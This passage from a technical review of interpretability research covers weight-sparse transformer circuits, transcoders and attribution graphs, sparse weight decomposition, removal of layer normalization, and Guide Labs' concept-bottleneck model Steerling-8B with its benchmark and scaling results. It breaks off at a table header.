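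Averaging is a poor way to count opening brackets because the average falls as the text gets longer. Suppose the model closes a list with two brackets when the average is above 0.15, and with one otherwise. After ten tokens, a flat list has one opening bracket, for an average of 0.1, and a nested list has two, for an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, so the model can be expected to close it with one bracket, which is wrong. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted avoids this problem by using the start marker's share as its unit, since that share shrinks at the same rate.

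Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two kinds of error:

- **Stray brackets.** An unmatched opening bracket in a comment above a flat list should raise the average and make the model predict `]]`. It did.
- **Long lists.** The complete model, with nothing switched off, should fail on long nested lists. It did, and its errors followed the falling activation of the channel that holds the average.

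Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. The best evidence in the paper that the circuits show how the sparse model works is that the researchers read a small part of it and correctly predicted mistakes by the whole model. The dense models' failure is weaker evidence, since they could share the weakness without sharing the mechanism. But the same things do seem to be hard for both kinds of model. Their losses on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points.

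The bracket circuit is also messier than the quotation circuit. The researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and scaled up others to compensate. The six channels in their account have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and 59 attention channels and neurons they left out have another 1,217. The researchers doubt anyone could trace this circuit without starting from the task.

The researchers worked out only the outline of a third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and fetch the type. Each of the three circuits took about one researcher-day, and the team picked them because they looked simple.

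### An independent replication

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. On two of the three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

Drori then tested the pruning program on a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "when" if it mentions a girl and "is" if it mentions a boy. The model had never learned to do this, but the program still found about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing between "she" and "he", took about ten nodes. Switching off thousands of nodes gives the program enough freedom to partly build a circuit instead of finding one. Drori attributes this problem to the pruning,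 not the sparse training. It casts less doubt on the bracket circuit, which passed a test on the complete model, than on the sixteenfold figure, which relies on an average of 20 circuit sizes.

### Describing one weight at a time

Circuits for 20 tasks cover little of what a model does, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started with individual weights instead of tasks. They picked nonzero weights at random from the MLP layers and had the language model Gemini 3 Flash describe when each one matters.

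For each weight, they set it to zero, ran the model on a body of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. Gemini saw those places, with eight tokens of context on each side, and wrote 100 candidate Python functions that return true where the weight should matter. To score a function, the researchers ran the model with the weight restored only where the function was true, and again with it restored only where the function was false:

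$$\text{score} = \min(\text{share of damage undone where true},\; 1 - \text{share undone where false})$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it where the function is true undoes 90% of the increase, and restoring it everywhere else undoes 10%, the score is 0.9. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. The second condition rules out a function that always returns true, which would get a perfect score. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the description "the token is `import` or `from`" passed and accounted for essentially all of the weight's effect.

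The final test is stricter. It scores each description on ten new samples of text and counts a weight only if the average score is reliably high.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed the ten-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

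The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights. An earlier summary of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the results of the looser test.

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. Sparse training raised the share of describable weights about sixfold, but even in the best model, 85% of the weights that have any effect have no short description that passes testing. The share that passed was higher among the most important weights. In the sparse models, it was about a quarter of those whose removal raises the loss by at least 0.0001.

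Some of the failures come from limits of the test. The functions can check only nearby tokens, so they can't express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight that helps close quotation marks, the best function limited to the current token scored −0.98, while one that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. Pass rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions. Stronger models produced higher pass rates, but the order of the four networks stayed the same. Pass rates should therefore rise as language models improve.

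Describing when a weight matters does not fully explain what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron that responds to numbers and found that some of its nine input weights mattered for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. This is more detailed than the label "number detector", but a reader would still have to work out how the nine weights combine and how the neuron's output affects the next layer.

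Labels for whole neurons are easier to produce. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) released a public viewer for OpenAI's model with an automatic label for every MLP neuron and residual channel. Standard labelling tools had produced useless descriptions such as "snippets of code", so the team wrote their own tool for labelling Python code, which gives labels such as "for loop and its iterable". They warn that nobody has fully validated the results.

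### What happens as the models grow

Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights, out of about 10 million to 1 billion in total. They plotted each model's loss on Python code, as a measure of capability, against the average size of its circuits. The best combinations of the two form a frontier.

At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights both shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss. Spreading the same connections over a wider network leaves fewer for each neuron, which makes the neurons easier to read. Training also has more places to put each connection, so the network can learn more.

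This is encouraging, but training for longer doesn't help in the same way. It lowered the loss but generally made the circuits bigger. Circuit size is also only one measure of readability. The researchers tried replacing every node's activation with one of two values, since a node that is either on or off should be easier to explain than one whose exact strength matters. By that measure, models with more nonzero weights did better at a fixed total size, the opposite of the result for circuit size.

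The main difficulty is that more capable models eventually need more nonzero weights, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, a model with 100 million nonzero weights would have 100 billion weights in total, and the hardware still has to process the zeros. Larger models also do more complicated things. Even on optimistic assumptions, the researchers expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people would need AI to understand them. They also acknowledge that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

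### The compute penalty

Gao and colleagues write that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense ones. They state this range in one sentence, without a supporting table or graph. It is best read as an informed estimate for the small models they trained, and it doesn't show whether the ratio grows or shrinks as models get larger.

Much of the computation in training these models is multiplication by zero. Graphics processors get most of their speed from circuits called Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of neighbouring numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else on the chip. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered irregularly, which engineers call unstructured sparsity. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights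 contains about 33 nonzero weights, but the Tensor Cores load and multiply all 32,768.

Better engineering could remove part of this waste:

- **Skipping the zeros.** The slower general-purpose part of the chip can process nonzero weights individually. The researchers found that this beats the Tensor Cores when fewer than 1% of weights are nonzero. Nvidia's hardware also has a fast mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but it can at most double the speed.
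- **Cheaper updates.** Skipping zeros is harder in training, because the program has to calculate an update for every zero weight to find out which ones should come back. It might be enough to estimate these updates, or to reconsider the choice of weights only occasionally.
- **Less wasted capacity.** Many neurons die during training, meaning that they stop contributing anything, and the method may not search efficiently for the best connections to keep. The gradual reduction from a dense network is expensive too, since for much of the training the model isn't yet very sparse.

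The team tried several of these ideas but left them out of most training runs, because rebuilding their software would have slowed the research. The current penalty therefore partly reflects the team's priorities, and someone could very likely reduce it.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless think that sparse models can never match dense ones in efficiency, even on specially designed chips. A chip for dense matrices can move numbers in regular blocks along short, fixed paths, but a chip for scattered weights needs wiring that can send any number anywhere. That wiring takes up space that could have held more arithmetic units. The argument is convincing, but it shows only that some penalty will remain, not how large it will be. A developer might accept paying three times as much for a model that people could read, while paying 100 times as much would rule it out for almost any commercial use.

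It also applies only to scattered zeros. Many large language models already use a mixture of experts, a design that divides parts of the network into blocks and runs only a few of them for each token. Skipping whole blocks of weights suits the hardware. The researchers would like to combine this design with sparse weights, and suspect it would help separate concepts as well as save computation.

In a forum post about the work, Gao and colleagues say their main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They have also begun to connect sparse models to existing dense ones through trained maps called bridges. A readable GPT-3 would be a major scientific achievement, but it would help make newer systems safe only if they contain the same circuits. So far the evidence that circuits recur across models is the shared trouble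 with long lists and the similar pattern of losses, both found in models far smaller than GPT-3.

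## Converting existing language models into readable replacements

Gao and colleagues designed their bridges to make a sparse model follow a particular dense model. Other researchers rewrite the dense network's own MLP layers, weight matrices or layer normalization. These methods differ greatly in how much of the original network they cover.

### Bridges between a dense and a sparse model

Gao and colleagues start with a trained dense model and train a weight-sparse model with the same number of layers beside it. A bridge connects the two before every attention step and every MLP. Its encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, using a linear map and then keeping only the largest entries. Its decoder, another linear map, translates back. Besides the sparse model's ordinary loss on text, training lowers two other errors:

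- **Translation error.** The encoder's output should match the sparse model's real activations, and the decoder's output should match the dense model's.
- **Hybrid error.** One model runs up to a bridge, the bridge translates its activations, and the other model finishes the computation. The hybrid's predictions should have a low KL divergence from the dense model's.

The hybrid runs are needed because two models can give the same outputs while computing them in a different order. Suppose the dense model identifies the type of a quotation mark in layer 1 and the sparse model does so in layer 3. A hybrid that switches from sparse to dense after layer 2 would lack that information, so its predictions would be worse. Training on hybrid runs pushes the sparse model to identify the type earlier.

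The researchers tested bridges on a four-layer dense model. They picked a sparse-model channel that seemed to have a clear meaning, changed its value, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. One channel tracked whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark. When they gave the dense model a double-quoted string and moved this channel towards its value for single quotes, the probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

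The other test used a second sparse model, bridged to the same dense one. Python requires a colon after `while True` but not after `return True`. One channel was strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, which all need a colon. Moving this channel towards its `while` value on a `return` line made a colon more likely, but the effect was clearly weaker than in the quotation-mark test. Gao and colleagues think they had edited only part of the dense model's information about how the line should end.

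These tests show that two hand-picked channels correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model works out the quotation mark or the colon by the same steps as the sparse one. Bridging also still requires sparse training, which takes a lot of compute. For frontier models, Gao and colleagues therefore suggest bridging only on a narrow range of text, such as text involving deception or refusals, and using the result as part of a structured argument that a system is safe.

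### Replacing the MLP layers

A transcoder is a wide layer trained to imitate an MLP layer, with only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version at Anthropic. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

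Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitated MLP output. JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real output, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Only about a hundred features are active on each token.

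The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLP layers and leaves attention unchanged. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which made the test harder than ordinary text. Even so, 50% is low for a model meant to stand in for the original. Small errors accumulate because each layer of the replacement receives slightly wrong output from the layers before it.

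For a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the divisors in its layer normalization, and the transcoder's error at each layer and token. In the replacement, they hold the patterns and divisors fixed and add each error back to the transcoder's output. If an MLP outputs 3.0 and the transcoder outputs 2.6, they add 0.4. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same method, notes that the resulting model behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt.

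That perfect match is not evidence of fidelity, because even a transcoder that always output zero would produce it. The error terms would then contain the whole output of every MLP. Fidelity depends on how much of the computation runs through features instead of error terms.

### Tracing one sum

With attention and normalization fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph. Error terms appear as nodes with no inputs, so a path traced back from the answer stops when it reaches one. Pruning removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounts for. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and researchers group similar features by hand before trying to read it.

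One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Other features estimate the sum at around 92. Together they favour 95. Unlike the adder extracted by MIPS, the model doesn't carry digits.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6" in the original model. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. So the graph correctly shows that the model handles the last digit and the rough size separately, but it doesn't predict every answer.

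The largest gap in these graphs is that they show what information an attention head moves from one token to another, but not why the head attended there. For example, the 18-layer model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traces the three letters to the last three words of the name, but "National" has almost no influence in it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend.

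Each graph also covers only one prompt. The transcoder's weights could in principle give one map for all prompts, but two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them by accident. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together makes the map more sensible, but the map then depends heavily on those frequencies and does poorly with features that suppress each other.

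### Later work on transcoders

Other groups have since rebuilt the method for small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, according to Neuronpedia, an interpretability website. They usually grade a graph by its replacement score and its completeness. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that runs entirely through features rather than error nodes. Completeness also gives partial credit when only some of a node's inputs are errors.

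Transcoders trained with the software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) reach a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Training one with 65,536 features in each layer of the Llama model took 17 hours on eight H100 chips, which many university groups could afford. However, the number of output weights grows quickly with depth, because each feature needs a separate output vector for every layer it can write to. A feature in the first of the Llama model's 16 layers needs 16 of them. The whole transcoder has about 18 billion output weights, compared with about 1 billion weights in the model it explains.

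*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improves the scores with a transcoder that shares one budget of 360 active features per token among all the layers, so layers that need more can use more. Compared with a fixed allowance for each layer, this raises the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008. These gains are small, and the scores depend partly on the number of active features. Another design had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, because it used 452 features per token.

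*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher match rate: its replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights chose the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. That study used prompts from its own tasks, whereas Ameisen and colleagues left out easy predictions, so the higher rate doesn't show that transcoders have become twice as faithful.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an existing GPT-2 further until most of its attention connections are zero. The new model needs 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the influence between features. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads cover 80% of the influence, while the dense version needs more than forty. Calculating a graph of these influences takes minutes instead of hours. It is much easier to see which heads carry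 information, but the graph describes the retrained model, not the original GPT-2.

### Neurons as a rival to transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues found that a model's own neurons made a worse replacement than transcoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski reversed that result with a small correction. They kept only the 50 or so most active neurons in each MLP layer and passed the layer's output through one trained linear map. This model's predictions were closer to the original's than the transcoder replacements' predictions were, even though its layers reproduced the MLP outputs less exactly. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems to make no difference to the model's behaviour.

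They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and about half of those were near copies of single neurons. If a feature disappears when the transcoder is retrained, it is hard to argue that the model itself uses it.

Transcoders still do better on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, and for about three quarters of them they found a transcoder feature that responded most strongly to that phrase, but almost no neuron did so. Neurons now look like the better starting point for tracing a behaviour in a model's later layers, since they take less compute and are known to be part of the model. A transcoder may be worth the extra compute for finding something rare and specific.

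### Splitting each weight matrix in two

A transcoder learns to imitate a layer from its inputs and outputs. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work on the weights directly. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ by the product of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, that are mostly zeros:

$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2 \qquad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero weights in } A \text{ and } B \text{ together}$$

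Here $h$ is a vector of the model's activations on real text. The solver holds $B$ fixed while it improves $A$ and discards its smallest entries. It then does the same for $B$ with $A$ fixed, and repeats both steps. This creates a new set of units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. Each unit reads from the few inputs where its column of $A$ is nonzero and writes to the few outputs where its row of $B$ is nonzero. A researcher can switch off one unit without changing what the others do in that matrix.

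The solver uses the activations to judge which errors matter. Yan and colleagues also tried a version that uses no text and makes $AB$ as close to $W$ as possible. When limited to a quarter as many nonzero weights as the original matrix, this version had a relative error in the weights of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version that uses text. But the text version kept the model's loss lower, so matching the original's weights more closely does not always preserve its behaviour better.

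For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, a version with half as many nonzero weights needed 16,384 tokens of text and raised the loss by 0.0009. A transcoder for the same matrix needed about 2 million tokens and raised the loss by 0.0005. Yan and colleagues then looked for circuits in both replacements, using tasks such as completing a span of years with a year later than the first. In one test, the smallest circuit that kept full performance had 12,303 connections in the sparser version and 184,320 in the transcoder.

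That fifteenfold difference overstates the method's advantage. The smaller circuit comes from a sparser version that raised the loss by 0.0083, several times more than the transcoder did. The transcoder's 184,320 connections also belong to only 48 features, each joined to all 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so a reader who labels features instead of tracing every connection would have 48 features to understand. When a standard transcoder replaced a whole MLP layer, as transcoders normally do, the results were more mixed.

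The method also applies to attention, which transcoders do not replace. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, keeping about a third of the usual number of nonzero weights. With the accumulated errors, the model's loss was 3.90. They then fine-tuned only the nonzero weights, which lowered the loss to 3.44. A sparse model of the same shape reached 3.45 when trained from scratch on about 140 times as much text.

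The comparison leaves out the text originally used to train GPT-2, and the sparse model was only 58% of the way through its planned training. Fine-tuning aimed at predicting text well, not at matching GPT-2's predictions, so the figure of 3.44 measures accuracy rather than fidelity.

This model keeps a third of its weights, so it is also far denser than OpenAI's sparsest ones, which keep about one in a thousand. Yan and colleagues checked the meaning of six units from the circuit for the year task. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, one to punctuation and one to names of species. The researchers add that a different sparsity level, text sample or starting point can produce a different set of units.

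The largest model they tried was Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights. They replaced one of its matrices using 2,048 tokens of text, and the loss changed by less than 0.001. One matrix is such a small part of the model that the result is weak evidence of what would happen if they replaced all of them.

### Removing layer normalization

The attribution graphs hold the divisor in each layer normalization fixed for one prompt, and the translation of transformers into D-RASP assumed that a constant could replace it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) instead trained GPT-2 models until they worked with a constant divisor.

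Replacing every normalization divisor at once ruined the model, so the researchers replaced one at a time with its average value and fine-tuned until the loss settled before replacing the next. They started with the MLP layers, then did attention, and finished with the final normalization layer. An extra penalty kept the spread of activations similar across tokens so that a constant would approximate each divisor well.

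| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Loss with normalization | Loss without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The models in the "with normalization" column had the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. The increase is small, but fine-tuning for longer didn't remove it. The amount of text needed grew more slowly than model size, so Baroni and colleagues expect the method to work on larger models.

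Researchers often estimate how much one attention head directly changes the score of the next token. In the original GPT-2 Small, the usual shortcut for this is off by 49% of the true effect on average. Removing normalization makes the shortcut exact. A related shortcut, which estimates effects that pass through later layers, didn't improve much, so normalization wasn't its main source of error.

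The losses in the table are on the kind of web text used for fine-tuning. On the Pile, a more varied collection, GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. The whole difference in the averages came from a tiny number of sequences on which the model was wildly overconfident. When Baroni and colleagues filtered out sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning text, the average fell to 2.40. A converted model can perform almost as well as the original on ordinary text and still fail completely on rare inputs. A test on text like the fine-tuning data would miss these failures.

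### Size, fidelity, coverage and cost

| Method | Largest model | Closeness to the original | What stays unread | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 4-layer model | One strong and one weaker steering effect | Everything outside the circuits studied | Training a sparse model, at 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Same top token on 50% of hard prompts (18-layer model) | Why heads attend where they do, and the error terms | 17 hours on eight H100s for a model with 1 billion weights |
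| Sparse Weight Decomposition, one matrix | Qwen3.5-27B | Loss changes by less than 0.001 | All the other matrices | 2,048 tokens of text |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition, all 48 matrices | GPT-2 Small | Loss of 3.44 after fine-tuning | Nearly all of the new units | About 21 million tokens |
| Removing layer normalization | GPT-2 XL | Loss rises by 0.025, with rare severe failures | All the weights | 800 fine-tuning steps |

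Cross-layer transcoders are the only method here that has produced explanations of a commercial model's behaviour, and they are the most useful for studying one prompt at a time. They are poor replacements because the version without error terms often produces different output from the original model. Sparse Weight Decomposition and the removal of normalization produce models that run on their own with a modest increase in loss. These models are easier to analyse, but somebody still has to work out what their tens of millions of remaining weights do.

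The methods change different parts of a transformer, so a researcher could remove normalization, make attention sparse, and then replace the MLP layers of the resulting model. None of these papers combines all three. Each step would move the model a little further from the original, and small errors can add up, as they do across the 48 matrices in GPT-2 Small.

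## Steerling-8B, a language model built around labelled concepts

To build a concept bottleneck, people list the concepts a network should use, label the training data with them, and train the network to base its predictions on them. This fixes the meanings of the units in advance, whereas researchers who replace part of a network usually have to work out afterwards what the new units mean. Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable AI, has used a concept bottleneck in Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (August 2026) called it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

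### From a bottleneck to a side channel

In the design Koh and colleagues published in 2020, one part of a network predicts a list of concepts from the input, and another part predicts the answer from that list alone. A network that identifies birds might score "red breast", "hooked beak" and "webbed feet", then add up the scores with different weights for each species. If the "webbed feet" score is wrong, a person can correct it and see how the answer changes.

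But the network loses any information the list leaves out. If two species differ only in leg colour and nobody listed leg colour, the network can't tell them apart. Later designs add a side channel for unlisted information. In their survey, Gao, Meng and colleagues still count these hybrids as interpretable by design, but note that the designs give up some structural fidelity for capability.

Concepts can also leak, because a concept's activation is a continuous number and training may store information in it beyond what the label describes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on Steerling, gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Changing that concept's activation has exactly the effect the arithmetic predicts, but the label "sports" describes only part of what changed.

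### Labelling the training text

Nobody could label a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs built an automatic system called Atlas. It works in three stages:

1. Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, typically of 150 to 256 tokens, and have the language model Mistral Small write 10 to 15 short tags for each. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. Sort the tags into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" end up together. Discard about 17,000 incoherent clusters, have Mistral Small name the rest, and merge near-duplicates.
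3. Train a small model to assign the resulting concepts to any chunk, and run it on the whole collection of 1.5 trillion tokens.

The final list has 33,732 concepts. Nearly all are topics, but about 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups, and eight relate to AI alignment.

The labels are fairly rough. Mistral Small also rated how strongly each assigned concept was present in its chunk, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.94, where 2 means weakly present and 3 means moderately present. In earlier stages, people rated small samples about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small did.

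Guide Labs also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each concept, the researchers listed the words that are much more common in its chunks than in all text. Nine people saw these lists for 100 concepts, without the Atlas names, and suggested their own names. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and that the list was incoherent or noisy in 17%.

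Eight people then rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. Names from Atlas averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names of similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or lower. This is good evidence that Atlas names its groups of text sensibly, but the word lists came from the text, so the study doesn't test what Steerling's internal units represent. To test that, Guide Labs had Mistral Small rate how well each name matched the tokens that Steerling's version of the concept favours most. For "academic publishers", suitable tokens would include "ISBN" and "paperback". The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

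### Splitting each logit

Steerling is a masked diffusion model. It starts with a block of 64 blank tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order, before moving to the next block. At each position, a transformer with 32 layers produces a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers. Before the output layer turns $h$ into logits, a concept module rewrites it as a sum:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{known concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unknown concepts}} + \;\varepsilon$$

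Each known concept has an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector $K_i$. The 101,196 unknown concepts work the same way, with activations $u_j$ and vectors $U_j$, but they are unlabelled and the model forms them during training. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what the concepts don't capture. In the finished model, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones contribute at each position.

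The output layer multiplies $h$ by a fixed vector $W_y$ for each token $y$, so the logit splits into the same parts. A known concept contributes $k_i \times (K_i \cdot W_y)$. Suppose two known concepts are active when the model scores the word "goal":

| Part | Activation | Score for "goal" | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Football" | 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| "Cooking" | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
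| Unknown concepts | | | 1.6 |
| Residual | | | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 5.0 |

Setting "football" to zero and leaving the other parts alone lowers the logit from 5.0 to 1.8. This change is exact, whereas post hoc methods usually have to estimate such effects.

The residual is defined as the difference between $h$ and the concepts' contribution, so the two add up to exactly $h$ even if the concepts are useless. While the residual is present, the output layer therefore receives the same vector as it would without the module. The error terms in Ameisen and colleagues' local replacement models guarantee a perfect match in the same way. The split is informative only if the named concepts account for much of the prediction.

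Several parts of the training encourage this. One loss trains the known concepts to match the Atlas labels. Since a label applies to a whole chunk, the program uses the activations at the chunk's blank positions to calculate the chance that the concept occurs at least once. For example, activations of 0.5 and 0.4 at two positions give $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$. Another loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known ones miss, and a third discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. Training also deletes the residual at random so that the model can't depend on it too heavily. To limit leakage, the program often replaces the model's concept activations with the true labels, but phases this out by the end of training.

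### How much passes through named concepts

Guide Labs measures concept contribution by adding the absolute values of the known and unknown contributions and dividing by the total including the residual. In the "goal" example, the known part is 3.2 − 0.6 = 2.6, so the concept contribution is (2.6 + 1.6) / (2.6 + 1.6 + 0.8), or 84%. Steerling averages 87.6%.

That average combines named and unnamed concepts. In the example, the result would still be 84% if the known concepts contributed 0.1 and the unknown ones 4.1. The published averages therefore don't show how much of Steerling's prediction passes through the 33,732 concepts that Atlas named.

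The unknown concepts outnumber the known ones three to one, and people have to interpret them post hoc, after training, as they do with sparse dictionaries. *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, updated March 2026), an essay by Guide Labs' chief executive Julius Adebayo, lists examples including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters.

Madsen and colleagues also trained a smaller model without the residual, which raised concept contribution to 100% by definition. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, was about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guide Labs' February release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. These results are compatible because the finished model had learned with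 a residual available, while the smaller one had to fit everything into its concepts from the start.

### Training and benchmark scores

Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens, using 320 Nvidia A100 chips for about three weeks. The model's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, began to fall about halfway through training. Guide Labs traced this to a schedule that blanked out a growing share of the text, up to about 80%. It then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens with a gentler schedule and more mathematics and code, which raised the MMLU score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

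Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with six openly available models. The scores in the last column are from after instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, and are based on a partly different set of tests.

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling | Average on 7 tests | Average on 6 tests after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
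| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | not given |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Before instruction tuning, the six models average 57.8 and Steerling scores about 11% lower, close to the "approximately 10%" that Madsen and colleagues report. That is a respectable score given how much less compute Steerling used. After instruction tuning, the gap with the five remaining models grows to 26%. LLaDA, which is also a masked diffusion model, is the most similar in design and scores about ten points higher than Steerling before tuning. All six models date from 2023 to early 2025, so Steerling would still be far behind current systems even if it matched them.

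These scores don't measure how much the concept module lowers performance, because the models also differ in their data, compute and training methods. Measuring that requires comparing models that differ only in the module.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues ran this comparison on small models. They trained ordinary left-to-right language models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module, at several compute budgets. For each family they found the lowest loss at each budget and fitted a power law:

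$$L(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, $a$ is a coefficient, and the exponent $\alpha$ is negative because loss falls as compute grows. If the module changes only $a$, the concept model's loss is higher by the same percentage at every amount of compute. If the module moves $\alpha$ closer to zero, that percentage grows with compute, and the method becomes less competitive as models get larger.

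Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary on the company's website, describes the result as "the same slope and a small constant gap". However, the fitted exponents in the paper differ. The two columns on the right show what they imply for a tenfold increase in compute, from $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$ operations.

| Type of model | Exponent without concepts | Exponent with concepts | Loss remaining without concepts | Loss remaining with concepts |
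|---|---|---|---|---|
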